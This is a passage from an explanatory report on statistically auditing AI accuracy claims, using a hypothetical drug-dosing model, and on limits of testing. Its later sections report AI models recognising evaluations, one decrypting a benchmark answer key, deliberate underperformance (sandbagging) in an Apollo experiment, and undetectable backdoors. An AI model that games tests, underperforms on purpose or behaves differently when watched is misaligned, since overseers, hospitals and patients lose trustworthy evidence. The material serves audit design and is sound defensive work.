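Accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. The 356 pairs with the same result on both versions cancel out, and the drop comes from the other 44, of which 30 got worse and 14 got better:

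drop = (30 − 14) / 400 = 4.0 percentage points

standard error = √((44/400 − 0.04²) / 400) ≈ 1.65 percentage points

The 95% interval for the drop is therefore about 0.8 to 7.2 points. It excludes zero, so the drop is probably real.

An auditor who had only the two averages would have to treat them as scores on unrelated sets of questions. The standard error would then be about 2.1 points and the interval about −0.1 to 8.1, so the same answers would show no significant drop. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a paired comparison is more precise because questions that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the noise. Li and colleagues lost this precision when their software failed to match questions with their rewrites.

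The two re-analyses of GSM-Symbolic show why an auditor should ask for results on each question. Ivanova and colleagues had only overall scores, which is probably part of why they found fewer significant changes than Długosz and colleagues.

A comparison with a control set needs even more data. If the excess drop is 3 points, as in the earlier example, and each set has 400 pairs of which 11% change, the interval for the excess is about −1.5 to 7.5 points, which is too wide to show whether memorisation contributed anything.

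### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

A company that wants to report "no significant drop" can do so by testing fewer questions. With 100 pairs, of which 8 get worse and 4 get better, the drop is still 4 points but is no longer significant. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes this point about medical trials: removing participants makes a study worse at detecting a difference without making the groups any more alike. Similarly, a contamination detector that finds nothing may have missed contamination that is there.

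An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no drop, and the auditor has to find evidence against that. An equivalence test starts by assuming the drop is at least as large as the equivalence margin. The company has to provide enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a small or noisy study makes its claim harder to support, not easier.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests, one for a difference beyond the upper margin and one for a difference beyond the lower. With a 5% error rate for each test, a result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. The auditor of the dosing model mainly needs the test for a drop, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

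With a 3-point margin, four audits might turn out like this:

| Pairs | Got worse | Got better | Drop | 90% interval | Is there a drop? | Is it under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 14 | 4.0 | 1.3 to 6.7 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | −1.7 to 9.7 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 125 | 95 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 800 | 44 | 44 | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 | Not shown | Yes |

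The dosing audit in the first row would fail even with a 5-point margin, because its interval reaches 6.7 points. The drop in the third row is real but small enough to accept.

The third row resembles a result from *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests found a difference between the languages for four models, but all 12 models in the analysis passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The four differences were no larger than 4.8 points. A model with a 4.8-point difference could not have passed with a 3-point margin, so readers need to know the margin to interpret "equivalent".

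### Choosing the margin

The drop in dosing accuracy that a hospital accepts should depend on the harm it could cause, so statistics can't determine it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale partly by comparing it with the spread of the scores, which may be reasonable for translations. But in a hospital with 1,000 orders a day, a drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy means 30 more wrong doses a day, although a pharmacist may catch many of them.

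Drug regulators already set the limits for equivalence before a trial starts. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for showing that two drug products are equivalent in the body, which requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

Even without fixing a margin in advance, the dosing auditor can report that the data make a drop of more than 6.7 points implausible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound and warns against presenting it as proof of equivalence.

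### How many pairs the audit needs

Suppose the model has no true drop and 11% of pairs change, as in the example. The parties accept a 5% chance of passing a model whose true drop is 3 points, and want an 80% chance of passing one with no drop. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.11 / 0.03² ≈ 760 pairs

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%.

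With 400 pairs, a model with no drop would pass the equivalence test only about 57% of the time. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against the product, and the fair response is to test more questions.

The test needs many more pairs if the model's true score drops slightly. A model that really loses 1 point needs about 1,700 pairs for the same chance of passing, and one that loses 2 points needs about 6,800, because it is only 1 point inside the margin. If the parties also want to rule out a 3-point rise, which could mean that the rewrites were too easy, a model with no true change needs about 1,050 pairs.

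### Several variants of one question

It is cheaper to write ten variants of 40 questions than one variant of 400. But if the model misunderstands one drug's dosing rule, it will probably get all ten variants of that question wrong, and the ten errors are mostly the same piece of evidence. With *k* variants per question and a correlation *r* between their results,

effective number of questions = total / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

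If *r* is 0.5, the 400 variants are worth about 73 independent questions.

Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the versions of each problem raised it to 1.62, about what 700 independent questions would give. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

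One remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Długosz et al., 2026) does with its paraphrases. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the variants of each one together, and recalculates the drop. Długosz and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each model, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The method is less reliable for small tests, and Arawjo warns against resampled intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions, based on simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

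Orders are also grouped by hospital. If all 400 orders come from one hospital, the audit has a sample of one for judging how much accuracy varies between hospitals, and adding more orders from that hospital would not change this.

### Repeated runs and imperfect graders

Because a model's answers vary between runs, some of the 44 pairs might have changed even without rewriting. The auditor can check this by asking the original questions twice. If 24 of the 400 results switch between the two runs, and the variants are equally unstable, this inconsistency accounts for over half of the variance in the paired comparison.

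Averaging several runs reduces this part of the noise. With five runs of every original and every variant, the interval would narrow from 3.2 points either side of the drop to about 2.4. More runs could not bring it below about 2.2, because rewriting affects some questions more than others. To narrow it further, the auditor needs more questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging can greatly reduce the gap in scores needed to show a significant difference between two models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of models that get about half the questions right needs a gap of about 11 points. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

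The auditor should average the scores of single attempts, since the company promises a correct dose at the first attempt. Taking the best or most common of five answers would test a different product. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change how well the model performs.

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same tasks each time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes two models with the same accuracy, one that always fails the same tasks and one that fails different tasks on each run. A hospital could send the cases the first model gets wrong to a pharmacist, but it couldn't predict which of the second model's answers to check.

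If a language model grades the answers, its mistakes add error that the usual formulas ignore. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications when analysts ignored variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. Adding questions makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that may be wrong. Arawjo shows that a grader in "substantial agreement" with people can still produce a convincing but false result. He recommends that people mark a random subset of answers, so the analyst can estimate the grader's bias and correct for it. The dosing audit needs human marking only for written advice, because a program can check a dose in millilitres.

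### Trying many rewrites

An auditor who tries 20 kinds of rewrite on a model with no weakness, and tests each at the 5% level, should expect one false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Holm's method controls this risk. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The 4-point drop in the dosing audit has a p-value of about 0.02. If that drop were the worst result from ten kinds of rewrite, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the auditor could no longer call it established.

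The correction works only if it includes every comparison that the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for all of them, not just those a user chooses to report. Before correction, Długosz and colleagues found 8 significant results among 20 models, where about one would be expected by chance.

The company could also try ten kinds of rewrite and publish only the three with the smallest drops. Requiring the model to pass an equivalence test on all ten would prevent this, but could be too strict. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a model with no drop, and the tests are independent, such a model would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The parties could instead name one main test in advance, or use enough questions to give each test a much higher chance of passing a model with no drop.

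### Serious errors that are rare

A dose 6% above the reference and a dose ten times too high each count as one error when accuracy is calculated. A regulator will want a separate limit on dangerous errors, but a test of ordinary size can't show that such errors are very rare.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random orders and finds no dangerous doses. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would still find none about 5% of the time. A 1% rate would mean ten dangerous doses a day in a hospital with 1,000 orders a day. After *n* random cases with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 orders. One dangerous dose in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

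The shortcut assumes that the cases are independent and that someone would notice any failure. Testing ten variants of each of 30 orders could provide little more information than testing 30 cases, which would put the limit near 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that report no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the dosing reviewers catch only half of all dangerous doses, the limit from 300 orders doubles to 2%.

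Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 test cases with no failures. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at three billion. The paper suggests proving mathematically that a program is correct for most inputs and testing only a sample of the rest. That might work for a conventional dose calculator, but such a proof is much harder to get for a language model.

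The auditor can also look where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures follow systematic patterns, and concentrates its tests on the inputs most prone to failure. The auditor then has to weight the results by how common those inputs are in practice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adjusts the model's word probabilities to make the failure more common, then estimates the original rate. An auditor with only black-box access couldn't use that method.

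### A failing group behind a good average

The 4-point drop could be spread evenly across patients, or it could look like this:

| Patients | Pairs | Originals right | Variants right | Got worse | Got better | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired kidney function | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 23 (57.5%) | 12 | 1 | 27.5 |
| All others | 360 | 334 (92.8%) | 329 (91.4%) | 18 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Total | 400 | 368 (92.0%) | 352 (88.0%) | 30 | 14 | 4.0 |

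The collapse in a tenth of the test barely changes the average, but 40 pairs are enough to detect it, since the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 12 to 43 points.

Smaller differences are much harder to measure. On the original questions, the model was 7.8 points less accurate for these patients than for the others, but the interval for that gap is about −4 to 19 points. The company promised a gap of no more than 3 points, and the data are too imprecise to show whether the model meets that limit.

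The two groups contain different patients, so pairing can't help here. If accuracy is 92% in both groups, an 80% chance of confirming the 3-point limit requires about 1,000 questions from each. A random sample in which one patient in ten has impaired kidney function would need about 5,600 orders. Drawing equal numbers from the two groups needs fewer, and overall accuracy can then be calculated by weighting each group's results by its real share.

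The auditor should name the important groups before testing. Dividing the results by drug, age, weight and hospital afterwards creates dozens of comparisons, and some groups will look bad by chance. If an unplanned comparison suggests a weakness in one group, the auditor can check whether it is real with a fresh set of questions about those patients.

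## What tests cannot rule out

Even after using every method described so far, an auditor has only the system's answers to a limited number of questions. In principle, a system that cannot work anything out could give the same answers.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that passes a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, and programmers list every one in which the machine's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It could reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A longer test would only need a longer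 list, so passing a test of any fixed length doesn't logically prove that a system works out its answers.

Block used his machine to attack a definition of intelligence, but such a machine would be much less of a problem for a hospital, because a dosing system that stored a correct answer for every possible order would pass any held-out test and also give every patient the right dose. The danger for a hospital is a system whose stored answers cover the test orders and few others.

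The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied to Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues that it could not physically exist. His argument starts with random sampling. If a system can answer no more than half of all possible questions, the chance that it gets over three-quarters of *k* random questions right is less than

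e^(−*k*/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A system that does this well on a large random sample can therefore almost certainly answer more than half of the questions in the population, including questions nobody has asked it.

English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of possible conversations and the size of the table needed to store them. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if his estimate were too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

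A large table also takes time to search, because no signal can cross it faster than light. Shieber's calculations in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) include this delay, which lowers the limit on test length to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could pass a test of less than six seconds.

### What the reply assumes

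Shieber's calculation requires the tester to draw questions independently and at random from the whole population, and to keep them secret until the test. Only the tester can be sure that these conditions were met. Shieber compares a published transcript to a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only what the program handles well. To an outsider, a transcript made from such chosen questions looks just as convincing as one made from random questions.

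The system must also work without hidden help, which test answers alone would not reveal. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Similarly, a dosing company could pass difficult test questions to a pharmacist.

For a dosing model, the most doubtful assumption is that the population of possible orders is too large to store. If every order combines one of 300 drugs, 150 body weights, 50 doses per kilogram and 20 concentrations, there are 45 million combinations, and a phone could store an answer to each. There are far more ways to phrase an order, but a program that can pick the four values out of the text doesn't need to store the phrasings. Shieber's argument works for open conversation, but it can't rule out a complete table of answers for a narrow numerical task.

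### Systems that are partly general

Block and Shieber were arguing about a machine that looks up everything. A real product could look up common orders and calculate the rest. Suppose its stored answers cover 60% of the orders in the population that the auditor samples, and it calculates 80% of the others correctly. Its accuracy is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%

A random held-out test would estimate this figure correctly. But at a specialist hospital where the stored answers cover only 20% of orders, accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%.

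A product could calculate some of its answers and look up the rest in a small table. Block's argument doesn't show that such a product lacks the ability to calculate, because it sometimes does calculate, and Shieber's storage limit doesn't exclude it, because the table is small. Shieber's sampling argument supports a conclusion about the share of orders the product gets right, but not about how it gets them right. To learn how accuracy will change at another hospital, an auditor has to test orders from that hospital, or change a rule so that the stored answers become wrong.

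Random sampling can also miss a harmful stored answer, as it can miss any other rare error.

### Products that recognise a test

All of this reasoning assumes that the system treats a test question the same way as a customer's question. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a system that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

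Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have produced the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

The cars could meet the limit, so the laboratory result was a fair measure of their capability, but it was a poor guide to how they performed for their owners. A dosing company could create the same gap by giving more computing time to questions it suspects are from a test, or by having a second model check those answers.

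An earlier case involved graphics cards, which reviewers often compared by how fast they ran the game Quake III. In 2001, the website HardOCP changed "quake" to "quack" in the game's program. On ATI's Radeon 8500 card, the renamed game ran more slowly but looked sharper. ATI's software had been checking for the game's name and lowering image quality to run it faster. People who played Quake III got the extra speed too, but the result would have misled anyone who used it to judge the card's speed in other games.

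Renaming the program was a clear test because it changed only the cue. For the dosing model, the cues might be the auditor's account, the tidy layout of the public test, or 400 questions arriving within an hour. The auditor can send the same questions again through an ordinary hospital account, at an ordinary pace and mixed with real orders. Because the questions are identical, a lower score can't be due to their difficulty. If the score stays the same, the auditor has ruled out only the cues that changed.

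### Hidden behaviours that testers cannot find

An auditor may be unable to guess the cue. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can build in a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that nobody else can find by testing. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. Anyone with the company's secret key can make a tiny change to an application so that the model approves it. Without the key, no practical amount of querying would find even one application on which the model gives a different answer from one without the backdoor.

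The proof covers classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. It also assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, which computers use to check where a message or software update came from. Much of internet security depends on the same assumption.

For some simple kinds of model, a stronger result shows that even someone with the finished model and all its training data can't detect the backdoor. The proof relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and it does not extend to today's large language models.

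Despite the theorem, the dosing auditor can use accuracy scores to estimate how often the model is right on ordinary orders. An altered model can be indistinguishable from an unaltered one only if the inputs that trigger its hidden behaviour almost never occur by chance, so its average accuracy is practically unchanged. But with black-box access, no number of tests can show that the model would never give a dangerous dose.

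A developer can plant such behaviours by adding training examples whose labels teach the model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the trigger if it enters training only through those labels. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and can then repeat the attacker's training procedure to learn the same rule. A trigger that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters fitted the theory.

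This is little help to the dosing auditor, who has neither full access nor a collection of known triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that full access doesn't by itself provide the examples. The proof also doesn't cover the methods that Goldwasser and colleagues used, which don't rely on labels.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside evaluators should be able to inspect a model's internals, because no set of test questions can cover every setting in which the model might behave differently. Inspection gives an auditor more chances to find a hidden behaviour, but the stronger 2022 result shows that it can't always find one.

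### Language models that notice tests

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then, so the leading ones can probably score higher now.

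Models sometimes recognise tests without being prompted to. In Anthropic's BrowseComp runs, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected on two problems that it was being tested, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. Together with more ordinary leaks, these two cases changed the score by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

A model can also score lower because it recognises a test. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiplication problems. It got 99% right when it had a reason to do well, but 34% after it read in a document that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The result shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not how often this happens, because the model is old and the researchers supplied the motive.

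A regulator checking an advertised score would worry more about a model that takes extra care when it suspects a test. There is some evidence that signs of scrutiny change behaviour. Kimi K3, for example, cheated less when a note announced a human review. But most experiments on test recognition measure safety-related behaviour, so they give little idea of how many points recognising a test might add to an accuracy score.

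The practical response is to make test questions hard to distinguish from real queries. The dosing auditor could mix them with real orders and ask pharmacists to pick out the test questions. If the pharmacists succeed, a model probably could too. Even if they fail, a model may detect a pattern they missed, so a text classifier is also worth trying.

### Hiding which questions count

A company's staff can recognise an audit that its software can't detect. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation into Meta's response to Japanese regulators looking for scam advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements than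 a systematic check would have found.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers a company would have to change to pass an audit. Their main example is a fairness test that compares how often a model's answer is yes for two groups of people. With 200 questions for each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two can hide a gap of one point.

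Accuracy is harder to fake. To turn a true accuracy of 85% into 92%, the dosing company would have to correct 28 of the 400 answers, perhaps by having a pharmacist check all of the answers before they reach the auditor.

The auditor can look for such changes with check queries, which are questions for which the auditor already knows what the product tells ordinary users. If the product gives a different answer during the audit, somebody may have altered it. Suppose the company alters *m* of *n* answers, the audit includes *k* check queries, and each check has a probability *q* of going unrecognised. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is

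1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

With 20 of 400 answers altered and 30 checks that the company can't recognise (*q* = 1), this gives

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If the company recognises half of the checks and leaves those answers alone, the chance falls to about 53%. With *q* = 1, the formula gives these results for other cases:

| Altered answers out of 400 | 10 checks | 30 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
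| 2 | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 28 | 52% | 89% | 99% |

Small manipulations are a problem for fairness audits, as the first row shows. Changing two answers is enough to hide a one-point gap, and even 60 checks would usually miss both changes.

The formula counts any mismatch as proof of manipulation, which is reasonable for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, but language models often give different ones. If 6% of the dosing model's results change between two runs without manipulation, 30 checks would still produce at least one mismatch about 84% of the time. The auditor would have to run each check several times and look for more mismatches than normal variation can explain.

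Godinot and colleagues also propose a way to stop the company from learning which questions the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the company records its model's answer to every one. It then gives the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, so it can't change them later without the auditor noticing. The auditor retrieves a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, which encrypts each request so that the company can't tell which answer it is supplying.

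A company that wants to cheat must now alter answers across the whole set. It also has to hide more of the problem, because it can't be sure what the random selection will show. The researchers calculated the effect for three datasets. In an audit for racial disparity in COMPAS, a US dataset used to predict reoffending, a company that wanted to hide half of the gap would need to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 checks, the chance of detection would rise from 68% to 90%. But for a dataset of hate speech, where the true gap was under one point and the smaller group made up about 8% of the data, the chance would rise only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

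The method would help the dosing auditor mainly by making cheating more work. With 2,000 candidate questions, the company would have to correct about 140 answers instead of 28. That is still 7% of the total, so each check would be about as likely as before to hit an altered answer. The company also knows all the candidate questions and could run a better system on all of them. Only the comparison with answers that ordinary customers receive would expose that.

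### What interactive proofs could add

Comparing many answers with trusted ones costs money, especially if pharmacists have to mark them. An interactive proof lets a tester with few resources check a claim made by a more powerful party it doesn't trust. The tester asks random questions that the other party could not keep answering convincingly if the claim were false. Shieber used the idea as an analogy for the Turing test. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies it to claims such as a model's accuracy.

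Suppose the dosing company claims 92%, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true figure is 89% or lower. The difference, *g*, is 0.03. Estimating accuracy that precisely takes a number of answers in proportion to 1/*g*², which is about 1,100 here. The exact number also depends on how much risk of error the parties accept. In the simplest version of the proof, the company does most of this work:

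1. The auditor chooses the questions after the company has fixed its model.
2. The company runs the model on all of them, marks the answers and sends the auditor the list of results.
3. The auditor confirms that the list supports the claim, then runs and marks a random selection independently.

To make 89% look like 92%, the company has to misreport at least 3% of the results. As the gap *g* between the true and reported scores shrinks, the number of checks needed to find a false entry grows only in proportion to 1/*g*. With 100 checks, the auditor would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, so the auditor marks 100 answers instead of 1,100.

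The saving applies to running and marking, but not to collecting real orders. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor must still collect about 1/*g*² real orders independently, however much it interacts with the company. With computer-generated patients, the auditor needs only about 1/*g*. The two sides can take the generator's starting number from a public lottery drawn after the company has fixed its model, so that neither can steer the choice of questions. But the result then describes the generated patients, who may differ from a hospital's real ones, especially in small groups such as people with severe kidney disease.

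Honest markers may also disagree. The method can allow for this if the difference *g* is more than twice their average disagreement. A 3-point difference would be large enough if pharmacists disagreed on 1% of answers, but not if they disagreed on 2%.

The proof also assumes that the model stays fixed. A company that recognised the auditor's repeated questions could give the same false answers again. The auditor therefore needs to run the checks on a copy that the company can't alter, or through an account that looks like any other customer's.

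### Whether customers get the tested system

Even an honest audit provides little evidence about a product that later changes. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. A dosing product could change under the same version number because the company updates the model, edits its hidden instructions, replaces the drug reference or, to save money, limits how long the model reasons.

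If the auditor can examine the files, the company can provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, instructions, software and settings before the test. A hospital that runs the product on its own computers can recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.

Most customers will use the product over the internet, where a published fingerprint doesn't show which files produced a particular answer. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot could help, but only if the company used enclaves to serve customers as well as for the audit.

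Without an enclave, the auditor can compare the audited system's behaviour with that of the product on sale. Godinot and colleagues suggest using the provider's public service to get the answers expected for check queries, which links the two systems. The dosing auditor could also put the 400 audit questions to the product again through a hospital's account. If two runs of the same version normally differ on about 24 results, a difference of 60 would be far more than chance would explain, and the company would have to account for it.

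When an auditor checks whether customers are getting the audited version, matching answers are weaker evidence than differing ones, because two versions can agree on 400 questions and differ on others. The company may also have stored its answers from the audit, so some of the comparison questions should be new to it. The auditor can put the questions to both versions on the same day, then repeat the comparison at unannounced times for as long as the product is on sale. When the company announces an update, the old score no longer applies, and the auditor has to test the new version.

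## What official rules and guidance ask for

As of early December 2026, no law in the EU or the US requires a developer to run all the tests described so far. Some binding rules cover some of them in general terms, but most of the specific advice is voluntary.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August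 2026.

Article 55 is about large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons, so a developer could comply fully and still advertise a contaminated score on a dosing test. The Act also requires developers to document evaluation results, but these can come from public tests.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the Act's detail. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show it some other way. Ten national and EU bodies that test AI note in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

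External validity means results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test itself, which it isn't if the model has memorised the questions. The Code's glossary lists keeping test data out of training and rerunning evaluations under varied conditions as examples of how to show internal validity. Because these are only examples, a developer can rely on other evidence instead.

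The duties for high-risk systems apply more directly to the dosing company's claim. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the dosing model scored 92% on the public test but 80% on hospital orders, the company could hardly declare 92% as the accuracy a hospital should expect.

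The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on sale. This data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act does not say how to establish independence. A separate dataset made of reworded training examples would not be independent in any useful sense.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Dosing software would probably be in the second group, because the EU treats software that guides treatment as a medical device.

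### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

The main US guidance on benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI wrote. NIST announced an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until March 31. The draft is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or test AI systems. It was apparently still not final in July, when the International Network cited the January version.

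NIST's draft guidance treats contamination as one of the risks to consider when choosing a benchmark. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked NIST to address this risk specifically for civil rights. They explained that a system may do well because existing benchmarks don't test the full range of discriminatory behaviour. That is a gap in coverage rather than contamination, and it needs a different remedy, because keeping the questions secret would not help if none of them concerned that behaviour.

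Internet access can also expose answers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI considers the decision to allow internet access particularly consequential. The draft advises evaluators to report uncertainty, qualify their claims and not generalise results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The dosing company's claim about "any adult dosing problem" would not meet that standard.

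The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, which measure how much a result depends on choices such as the format of the prompt. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, asks NIST to go further and include perturbation testing in its guidance on designing a test, with reworded prompts, reordered data fields and simulated software faults. The proposal is based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents often coped with real faults, such as a tool that timed out, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently.

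They also proposed the qualification that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone, which would matter to a hospital. The draft already encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for each question, which an outside analyst needs for a paired comparison.

NIST has published related guidance since then, including its report on statistical models, AI 800-3. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST introduced a draft on assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it opened another draft for comment from late November until February 22. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help.

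### Blind data at NIST

NIST also runs a testing programme that requires unseen test data. NIST (2026) set out the plan for the programme, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on July 24. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs the test in a closed environment. To address the mutual privacy problem, AITE relies on both sides trusting a neutral third party, whereas Google DeepMind's pilot used an enclave.

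Any organisation that accepts the rules can apply to AITE, so a hospital could offer a set of dosing orders. It might wait a long time, because AITE will accept very few additions in its first phase. AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets eventually.

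NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, but it warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. It thinks some generalisation may become possible once AITE covers many datasets. Companies can't present a result as a government endorsement.

### The US framework for access before release

An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments of what the models could do in an attack, so they would not examine a claim about dosing.

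Outsiders also cannot tell whether the questions in the White House's AI testing framework are new to the models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the metrics or when companies would start using it. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that this had not changed.

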